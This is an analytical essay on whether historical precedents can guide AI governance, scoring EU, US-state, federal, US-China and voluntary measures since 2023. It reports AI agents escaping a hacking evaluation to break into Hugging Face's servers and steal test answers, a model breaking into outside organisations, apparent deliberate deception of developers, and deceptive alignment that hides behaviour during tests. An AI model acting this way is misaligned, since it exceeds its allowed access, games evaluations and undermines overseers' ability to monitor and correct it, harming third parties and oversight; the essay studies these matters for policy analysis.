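Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the second premise most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to describe a tool that people can keep under control and whose effects on society take decades to arrive. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

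Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with them, and getting those products adopted. They argue that the last two steps set the pace of AI's impact, however fast the methods improve. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Generative AI looked similar in its early years. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using it, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

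Danger slows adoption further. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving produces better data, but the process took more than two decades because companies couldn't let unsafe cars practise freely on public roads. Hospitals learned caution from a sepsis-detection tool made by the software company Epic, which did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real wards. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis.

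Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies have often raced to cut corners on safety. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking firms did so while other people bore the harm from accidents, and stopped when regulation made the firms pay for it. With self-driving cars, the companies with worse safety records also did worse commercially. Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence, while the more cautious Waymo took the lead.

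Social media went differently from transport for two reasons. After a car crash, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do. Transport regulators have also had over a century to develop standards, and early carmakers didn't regard safety as their responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

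The continuity case therefore predicts that governance will repeat its familiar failures as well as its familiar successes. It also leaves out military AI and assumes that harm comes mainly from using AI, not from developing it. A system that did serious damage while still inside the company that built it would bypass the slow stages the argument depends on.

### Time to respond

People who expect AI to outrun institutions usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then does the same. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson praises the continuity case and finds that it fits the economic evidence so far, but notes that cars never turned themselves into fighter jets. He reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that AI will reach the threshold of self-improvement by 2028.

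How much time this would remove depends on whether the speed-up happens once or compounds. Suppose a dangerous level of AI is four steps away, and each step would take five years at the old pace. If the pace doubles once, at the start, the total falls from 20 years to 10. If it doubles again at each later step, the total is about 4.7 years, and the last step takes less than four months. Slow legislatures might cope with a single doubling but not with repeated ones.

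The most striking recent evidence of a speed-up is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 models for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

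There are more ordinary explanations for this. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once. If so, the company was catching up, and the line should flatten. Broader measures of capability haven't shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

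The pattern across companies also suggests something less dramatic than a compounding speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread, compares companies on an index that combines many tests. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each then stayed fairly steady. This looks like one improvement in training methods that reached the two companies at different times. Another thread, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), finds that METR's data on Anthropic fit a sudden jump followed by a pace about 1.6 times the old one. On that estimate, AI may have contributed to the speed-up, but much less than the sevenfold figure suggests.

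People inside the companies give more weight to self-improvement. Faridi (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* that Kavukcuoglu considers it a significant factor in the lab's recent gains. Outsiders find such statements hard to check. Evaluators saw confidential evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what they found informative, and much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Kapoor and colleagues ran their own tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. AI does much better on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

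AI progress has sped up, but nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether the gains will compound. The time available for governance also depends on what people decide. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measures. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. If companies kept to such limits, governance itself would provide some of the time needed to govern AI.

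### How fast people are adopting AI

The figures on adoption depend heavily on the question. The share of American businesses telling the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). When the bureau then asked about AI in any business function, the figure jumped to about 18%. On the broader question, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Among firms with five to nine employees it was 21%. Because of an executive order, the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" since 19 October, which may again make new figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

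FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a higher figure than the Census, reporting that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. A firm that pays for AI presumably uses it, so the two sources probably describe different sets of businesses.

AI use is widespread but still shallow. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. AI was in use at 69% of their firms, but the executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In the Census survey that Tabarrok describes, 95.7% of businesses reported no change in total employment.

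This supports the continuity case on jobs and economic growth. Radiology is a good example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but Prospect, a British magazine, reported in 2025 that the clinic had hired 55% more radiologists since Hinton's remark. Adoption among large firms in 2026 is still a reason for caution, because it rose by about ten percentage points in eight months, which doesn't look much like the pace at which electricity spread.

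Adoption also matters much less for some dangers than for others. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. A criminal can use a new model against a hospital on the day it comes out, even if the hospital may take ten years to reorganise around AI. They also estimate that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. For misuse, institutions have roughly as long to prepare as a new ability takes to spread among attackers, and the slow history of electrification is no reason to expect more time.

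### Room to learn from errors

Supporters of the novelty argument doubt that people can make AI safe by learning from each accident, as they did with flying, because the first serious AI failure could be irreversible.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that serious failures will usually follow smaller ones. They imagine a robot whose owner sends it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its makers would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with bigger tasks. Financial regulators learned in a similar way from the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, and introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

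How much history can help depends largely on how many failures people can study before one is irreversible. Suppose institutions need to see ten failures before they know how to prevent the rest. The chance that none of the ten is irreversible is about 90% (0.99¹⁰) if 1 failure in 100 is irreversible, but about 11% if 1 in 5 is. The early failures also have to resemble the later ones. Regulators who study ten chatbots that invent legal cases may learn very little about a system that can break into a power grid.

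Thompson's main objection to the continuity case, as Kapoor and Narayanan summarise it, is that AI is abnormal because its risks are emergent, meaning that they appear without anyone designing them and may be unknown even to the developers. Regulators can't easily prepare for an ability that nobody knows a model has.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* replies that powerful technologies, from cars to social media, have always had unpredictable effects. This answers only part of the objection, because "emergent" can describe either a technology's effects on society or its capabilities. Nobody foresaw everything that cars would do to cities, but engineers knew roughly how fast a car could go before they sold it. AI companies sometimes discover what a model can do only after training it. Many past technologies had surprising social effects, but far fewer had basic abilities that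 their makers didn't know about.

A better reply comes from computer security. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that for years automated tools have been finding software flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders used the same tools, often with better access to the systems they were protecting, and software became safer. But they admit that the transition was rough. When malware first spread through networks, teenagers could bring down major websites. The precedent is evidence that people can recover from serious harm, so it is useful only if the harm is recoverable.

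Strange behaviour by an AI doesn't by itself show that people can no longer learn from its errors. The writer in Prospect, though deeply sympathetic to the continuity case, uses an episode from May 2025 to argue that AI isn't normal. For about a day Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up claims of violence against white South Africans in answer to unrelated questions. Aircraft don't do anything comparable. But users noticed at once, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and reversed it. The episode slightly favours the continuity case because it is an example of learning from errors.

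### A technology that acts against its governors

Unlike CFCs, an AI system might behave differently when it is being inspected, if it could recognise a test and had some goal that it would pursue more freely afterwards. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and limit what any system can do.

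Their broader argument is that organisations will give AI important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. People usually come to trust machines this way, but deception would make it fail. If a safe system and a deceptive one both pass 99% of low-stakes tests, each pass has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no number of passes is evidence of safety. If better tests catch the deceptive system 30% of the time and the safe one still passes 99%, each pass has a ratio of 0.99 / 0.70, or about 1.4, and ten independent passes favour safety by about 32 to 1. The argument therefore depends on whether tests improve faster than systems learn to recognise them.

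Some recent incidents make the worry less hypothetical. Amodei described an attack by AI agents, and dprkay links to an OpenAI report on a breach of the company's own infrastructure on 19 July 2026, during the ExploitGym evaluations. OpenAI lists the breach among its misalignment reports. The breach shows that AI systems can cross boundaries their developers set for them, but because OpenAI found it and published an account, it doesn't show that they can do so undetected for long.

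Past dangers were also less passive than the novelty argument implies, because the people behind technologies such as chemicals and aircraft resist regulation. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme, and two Boeing pilots misled the FAA. Tax inspectors, bank supervisors and counterintelligence officers routinely deal with people who are trying to fool them. If AI acts against its governors, these cases become better precedents than the ozone treaty, though less encouraging ones.

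Some differences between AI and a fraudster, such as AI's speed and the number of copies that can run at once, would make detection harder. Others make it easier, since developers can test the same system thousands of times and look inside it, which bank supervisors can't do with bankers.

### Institutions that the technology changes

AI could change how its regulators think, what information reaches them and who pays for election campaigns, whereas the FAA could regulate aircraft without aircraft changing any of these. Officials may rely on AI to draft rules and summarise evidence, and AI companies could become rich enough to dominate the politics of AI regulation.

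Some earlier technologies also reshaped the institutions that governed them. Railways created some of the largest companies of their time, and governments had to invent new kinds of regulator to deal with them. Industrialisation crowded people into cities under harsh conditions, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that it helped to produce both modern capitalism and the socialist movements that opposed it. Institutions eventually adapted, but the reforms took generations. These cases suggest that adaptation is possible but slow, so they are weak support for optimism if AI leaves little time to adapt.

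Many of the problems people fear in governing AI are already familiar. Anthropic used an ordinary legal right when it redacted METR's evidence, which left outsiders knowing less than the company about a question of public safety. Regulators of leaded petrol had the same problem a century ago. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the American government's weak record of preparing for technological harm to procedures and vetoes that accumulated over decades, which AI did not cause.

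Using AI to supervise AI is newer. If a human reviewer and an automated one each miss 10% of dangerous faults, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. But if the human relies on the automated reviewer's summary half the time, and in those cases misses every fault the automated reviewer missed, the share missed by both rises to 5.5%. A government could double its checks on paper and get much less protection than it expects. Past inspection records mostly don't include this problem, so they should count for less where officials depend on the systems they inspect.

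### Whether the argument can ever lose

A more basic criticism of the novelty argument is that no evidence could count against it. If someone cites past success in controlling dangerous things, or a bottleneck such as a shortage of chips, supporters can answer that a sufficiently capable AI would escape that kind of control or find a way around the bottleneck. Because the system doesn't exist yet, they can give it whatever abilities the argument needs. Critics add that predictions deserve little trust when they are derived from the idea of intelligence rather than from observation.

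The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* comes close to making a claim that no evidence could refute. It predicts a loop of self-improvement that ends with models so capable that arguments about what AI can't do become irrelevant. The prediction is bold, but it can be tested because the paper gives a mechanism and a period of two to ten years. If no such loop has begun by 2035, ten years after the paper's publication, the prediction will have failed.

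Defenders of conceptual arguments reply that history can't answer every question. The spread of electricity is a reasonable guide to how quickly firms will adopt AI, but a poor guide to whether AI could do all mental work, because electricity never had a plausible way of doing that work. Where no past case shares the relevant mechanism, people have to reason from how the new technology works. This seems right, but if the only available method has a weak record, the range of estimates should be wide.

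The continuity case could become just as hard to refute. Thompson lists things that its supporters can call normal, including bubbles, monopolies, job losses, early safety disasters and contests between attackers and defenders. If slow effects and surprising effects both fit the view that AI is normal, almost nothing would show that it isn't. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be right, but it is more useful to ask what evidence would prove the essay wrong.

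Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They name rapid adoption in high-stakes work as the development that would make regulation harder. They also say they expect AI to follow past patterns only "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary", so someone who thinks AI is different can respond by providing that evidence.

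### When past cases can settle a question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the opposite complaint in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), arguing that people were using the outside view to end discussions about AI that the evidence had not settled.

Yudkowsky accepted that past cases are sometimes enough to predict a new one. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which they said was when they usually finished. A forecaster who knows this can ignore a student's plans and predict that the next essay will be finished one day before the deadline. This works because there are many past cases, probably with the same causes, and the new case differs from them no more than they differ from each other. Yudkowsky compared it to drawing another ball from the same barrel.

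Yudkowsky thought forecasts about AI were nothing like this. The economist Robin Hanson had pointed to a few accelerations in history. Human populations doubled about every 230,000 years in the age of hunting and every 860 years after farming began, and industrial economies doubled every 15 years. Hanson suggested that in the next stage the economy would double every week or two. Another commenter grouped predictions of transformative AI with beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly always been wrong. Yudkowsky said he could equally well choose the origin of life as the reference class. Whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that their reference class had been the right one.

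Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to stop the discussion and had made many other arguments about AI. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a range, based on how well grounded their concepts are. He suggested that each side defend its concepts, including "intelligence" and "self-improving", by showing how well other people had used them to make predictions.

Yudkowsky's barrel suggests a check on the governance record. An analyst can hide the outcome of one past case, predict it from the others, and repeat this for every case. If the ozone treaty, the financial crisis and aviation don't help predict each other, we have little reason to expect them to help predict how governing AI will go. If they do, anyone who wants to exclude AI has to show that it differs from these cases more than they differ from each other. The check would need many more cases than people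 usually cite, and the forecaster should be someone who doesn't already know the outcomes.

### Tests for an honest claim of novelty

Both complaints are about arguments that nobody can check. A claim that AI is different deserves weight if it passes three tests. It should name the mechanism that breaks the precedent, say which past cases that mechanism excludes and which it leaves standing, and predict something that people could observe before it is too late to act. This is how the four conditions could meet them:

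| Condition that AI may remove | Mechanism | Precedents most weakened | Early sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to respond | AI speeds up AI research, and the gains compound | Aviation, the ozone treaty | Several companies' progress speeds up repeatedly, not just once |
| Room to learn from errors | Early failures are harmless or irreversible, with few in between | Aviation | New models cause serious incidents unlike any earlier ones |
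| A technology that does not act against its governors | Systems recognise tests and change their behaviour | Safety testing of ordinary products | Better tests keep revealing deception that earlier ones missed |
| Institutions that the technology does not change | Officials depend on AI to check AI | Independent inspection | Human and automated reviewers increasingly miss the same faults |

By December 2026, the claim about time passes the first two tests, but the evidence on the third is mixed because progress has sped up but may not be compounding. The claim about deception has a clear mechanism and some early signs. The claim about errors is harder to assess, because there could be no serious incidents either if the technology is safe or if its first serious failure is still to come. Its supporters should say in advance what kind of smaller incident they expect.

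The claim that "AI is unlike anything before it" may be true, but it fails all three tests. The atomic bomb was unlike anything before it, and no one in 1945 could tell from that whether the next eighty years would bring a nuclear war.

### Why novelty is not evidence of failure

If AI is too different for history to help at all, the four successes that raised the chance of AI going well from 50% to about 63% in the earlier illustration count for nothing. The estimate then returns to 50% rather than falling to, say, 10%. Someone who is 75% sure that the record is irrelevant should estimate about 53% (0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 63%).

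The same applies to past failures. Pessimists who say AI is too new for the ozone treaty to matter can cite the financial crisis only if they show that AI shares the conditions that caused the crisis but lacks those that made the treaty succeed. To show this, they would have to compare AI with both cases, which the argument from novelty was meant to avoid.

A missing condition can itself be evidence that governance will fail. Suppose institutions have a 60% chance of handling AI well if they have ten years to respond and a 20% chance if they have two. Someone who thinks the two timelines are equally likely should put the chance of success at 40%, while someone who gives the shorter one only a 10% chance should put it at 56%. They can agree that AI is unprecedented and differ only about how fast it is moving, which better data from AI companies could help settle.

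## Scoring the governance of AI since 2023

Since 2023, governments and companies have made a growing number of rules for AI itself. These rules are the closest precedents for governing transformative AI because they involve many of the same companies and regulators, the same kind of technology, and the same problem that developers know far more about their systems than outsiders do.

The record of AI governance since 2023 is still weak evidence about governing transformative AI. Most of the rules are less than a year old or haven't taken effect, and existing systems are less capable than transformative AI would be. Success with easier systems may not carry over to harder ones, and failure with them is more worrying, although new regulators often start badly and improve.

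The cases are also few and closely linked. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, notes that California's AI law inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, and the same few companies fall under all three. In statistics, *n* cases with a correlation of *r* between every pair provide about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, chosen for illustration, seven cases count as 7 / 4, or fewer than two.

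### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, with duties starting in stages. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had duties since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

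An incident tested these rules almost at once. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED, a public broadcaster in the same city, reported that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

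The AI Office moved fairly quickly. It sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that by October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that one of Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient. This is a decent start for an office whose evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

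However, the Act may not cover what happened. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think its research exemption covers testing, the stage at which these incidents occurred. The EU was also slow to find out. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament, complained that it had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

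The EU has meanwhile postponed the Act's largest set of duties, which are for "high-risk" AI such as systems that screen job applicants. These duties were due to start in August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the start moves from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement.

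Michael McNamara, a member of parliament who helped negotiate the postponement, argued in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the delay extended certain timelines while keeping the Act's structure intact. That is fair, but the EU still missed a deadline it had set for itself and known about for two years. The delay is weaker evidence about governing the most dangerous AI, because the rules for the most advanced models started on schedule.

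The same regulation bans AI "nudification" (making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent) and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to apps built to produce such material, and to general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the starting date as 2 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether developers are complying.

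As with ozone, whether this ban was quick depends on the starting date. The first widely known nudification app, DeepNude, appeared in 2019, seven years before the ban. But the EU acted within a year of the scandal that began around the end of 2025, when users of the chatbot Grok made huge numbers of sexualised images of real people. This fits the earlier pattern of institutions responding faster to visible harm with identifiable victims.

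### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers of the most advanced models publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies of this size.

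The attack on Hugging Face did not trigger the reporting requirement in SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

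Snow's reading is open to dispute. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks it is "far from clear" whether the breach required a report under the laws of any of the three states. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, said at a panel described in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* that, of everything the outside investigators reported, the apparently deliberate deception worried him most. That is close to what the law's clause on deception describes. But a reporting law doesn't work well if experts can't tell whether a break-in at another company by hundreds of AI agents must be reported.

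Critics had predicted other weaknesses. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that California has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), so whistleblowers may not come forward. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that the bill's author, Scott Wiener, thinks the veto was a mistake.

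New laws in New York and Illinois may close some of these gaps. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could check information that California has to accept without verification.

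OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This resembles DuPont's support for limits on CFCs in 1986. A company that has already decided to pay for extra precautions gains if its rivals have to pay too, so OpenAI's reversal makes a stronger law more likely, whatever its motive.

### Action and inaction in Washington

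The federal government acted early and then reversed itself. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report the training of very large models and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

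Congress has acted on a narrower problem. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gave online platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a complaint. Like the European ban, this law deals with an obvious harm that nobody defends.

There is much less to score on larger dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found no concrete federal action even on measures that both optimists and pessimists about AI support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They argue that this is because preparing hospitals and power grids for AI-assisted attacks requires many agencies and money from Congress, while a president acting alone can restrict AI companies. If so, federal action is likely to be sudden and to depend heavily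 on who is president, which makes past inaction a poor guide to what the federal government would do after a disaster.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, started talking about AI at the highest level in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

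Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Biden and Xi had made a narrower pledge in 2024 to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons.

This is a change from 2025, when the two governments did not seem to share a view of the danger. But neither has accepted a published limit that the other could check. The closest nuclear precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The hotline was useful, but it did not stop either side from building more weapons.

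### What companies promised

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including promises to test their models and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

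These scores measure disclosure, so they probably understate compliance. A company may have good security that it prefers not to describe to potential thieves. But a promise that nobody outside can check is worth much less to the public, and giving a company zero for disclosing nothing is reasonable if the promise was meant to reassure people.

A second set of promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was easier to check. Companies agreed to publish policies on how they would handle severe risks from their most advanced models. Twenty companies eventually signed, and METR counted twelve that had published such a policy by 2025. That rate is higher than critics of voluntary rules might expect, but publishing a policy is much easier than following it when a rival is about to release a better model. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its policy that it might adjust its requirements if another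 developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recently warned that many of them were quietly walking back their commitments. SB 53 makes this harder, since a company that breaks its published framework can now face a penalty. But it also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

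### The scorecard

This table applies the four standards of success to each item:

| Item | Adopted | Obeyed | Harm avoided | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Under investigation | Did not prevent the 2026 break-ins | Unclear |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | Yes, but postponed | Not yet in force | No evidence | Higher than the EU expected |
| EU nudification ban | Yes | Too early | Too early | Probably low |
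| California's SB 53 | Yes | Mostly unchecked | Did not prevent the 2026 break-ins | Low |
| New York's and Illinois's laws | Yes | Not yet in force | No evidence | Unclear |
| Federal rules for the most advanced models | Revoked in 2025 | Nothing to obey | No evidence | Low |
| US-China talks | A dialogue, with no published limits | Nothing to obey | No evidence | Low |
| Voluntary commitments | Yes | Partly | Did not prevent the 2026 break-ins | Low |

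Six of the eight rows contain rules that are in force or on the way, but none contains clear evidence of harm avoided. The success rate is therefore 75% if such rules count as success, and 0% if success requires clear evidence of harm avoided. The 0% figure is harsher than the evidence justifies, because governance may have prevented harm without leaving public evidence. If a company had delayed a dangerous model because of a safety framework, outsiders might never have heard about it.

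### How observers read the record in autumn 2026

People who think governments are falling behind mostly compare the rules with the technology. The Stanford panel in September said AI capabilities were advancing faster than the science needed to understand them, and that competition between companies and between countries made it hard to slow down. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims and to use its full powers, including fines.

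Others point to how much law there already is. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* similarly praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment. The number of state laws is good evidence that legislators are paying attention, but many of the laws deal with matters such as deepfakes or government software purchases and would not stop an AI system from escaping its test environment.

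*Trust but Verify* takes a middle position. It warns that regulating early may lock in bad policy and regulating late may leave people unprotected, and it defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws. By that standard, the law failed its first big test, because the state learned about the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI and outside investigators rather than from a required report. The public hearing and OpenAI's request for a tougher law suggest that California may still learn from the incident.

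### What the record supports

The record is strong evidence that institutions will respond to AI in some way. Legislatures in Europe and the United States have passed laws about catastrophic risks from AI before any catastrophe, which they did not do for leaded petrol or mortgage derivatives.

The evidence on timing is mixed. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction, and California passed SB 53 about 28 months later. That was fast, since the step from warning to action took 13 years for the ozone treaty and 48 for American cuts in leaded petrol. But the EU gained the power to enforce its rules for advanced models days after the Hugging Face attack, and neither European nor Californian legislators had clearly provided for accidents during a company's own tests. That omission matters more than an ordinary drafting mistake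 because a future system could do serious damage before it goes on sale.

There is almost no evidence on whether the response will prevent irreversible harm. Suppose that AI systems up to now had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe under bad governance and a 1% chance under good governance. The absence of a catastrophe then favours good governance by a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01.

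The burden of compliance has been tolerable so far, mainly because the rules require little. The EU is the exception, and it conceded in its own regulation that the burden was heavier than expected. The record of disclosure without inspection is discouraging, because companies have published many documents but regulators have had few means of checking them.

### What would change the score

Some of the missing evidence should arrive by the end of 2028:

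| What to watch | Would raise the score | Would lower it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic | The AI Office orders changes or imposes a fine | The research exemption ends the inquiry and nobody amends it |
| Incident reporting in New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Regulators hear of a serious incident before the public does | They read about it in the press |
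| California's incident summaries from 2027 | They describe serious incidents that were not already known | They are empty in a year with known incidents |
| The EU's high-risk duties on 2 December 2027 | They start on time | The EU postpones them again |
| Illinois's audits from 2028 | Auditors find faults and companies fix them | Auditors see only what companies choose to show them |
| The US-China incident channel | Officials use it in a real incident | It lapses after a political dispute |
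| Congress | It passes a law with outside testing, as Amodei proposes | It blocks state laws and puts nothing in their place |

Some of these signs are weak evidence at first. The AI Office has not announced a fine in its first four months, but the EU took more than two years to issue its first fine under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Suppose a serious regulator had a 95% chance of issuing no fine by now and a timid one had a 99% chance. The ratio of these probabilities is about 0.96, so the absence of a fine is almost no evidence either way. If there is still no fine by December 2028, and the probabilities by then are 30% and 90%, the ratio is one third, which is real evidence of timidity. Compliance by companies would also explain an absence of fines, so the test is fair only if there are violations to punish.

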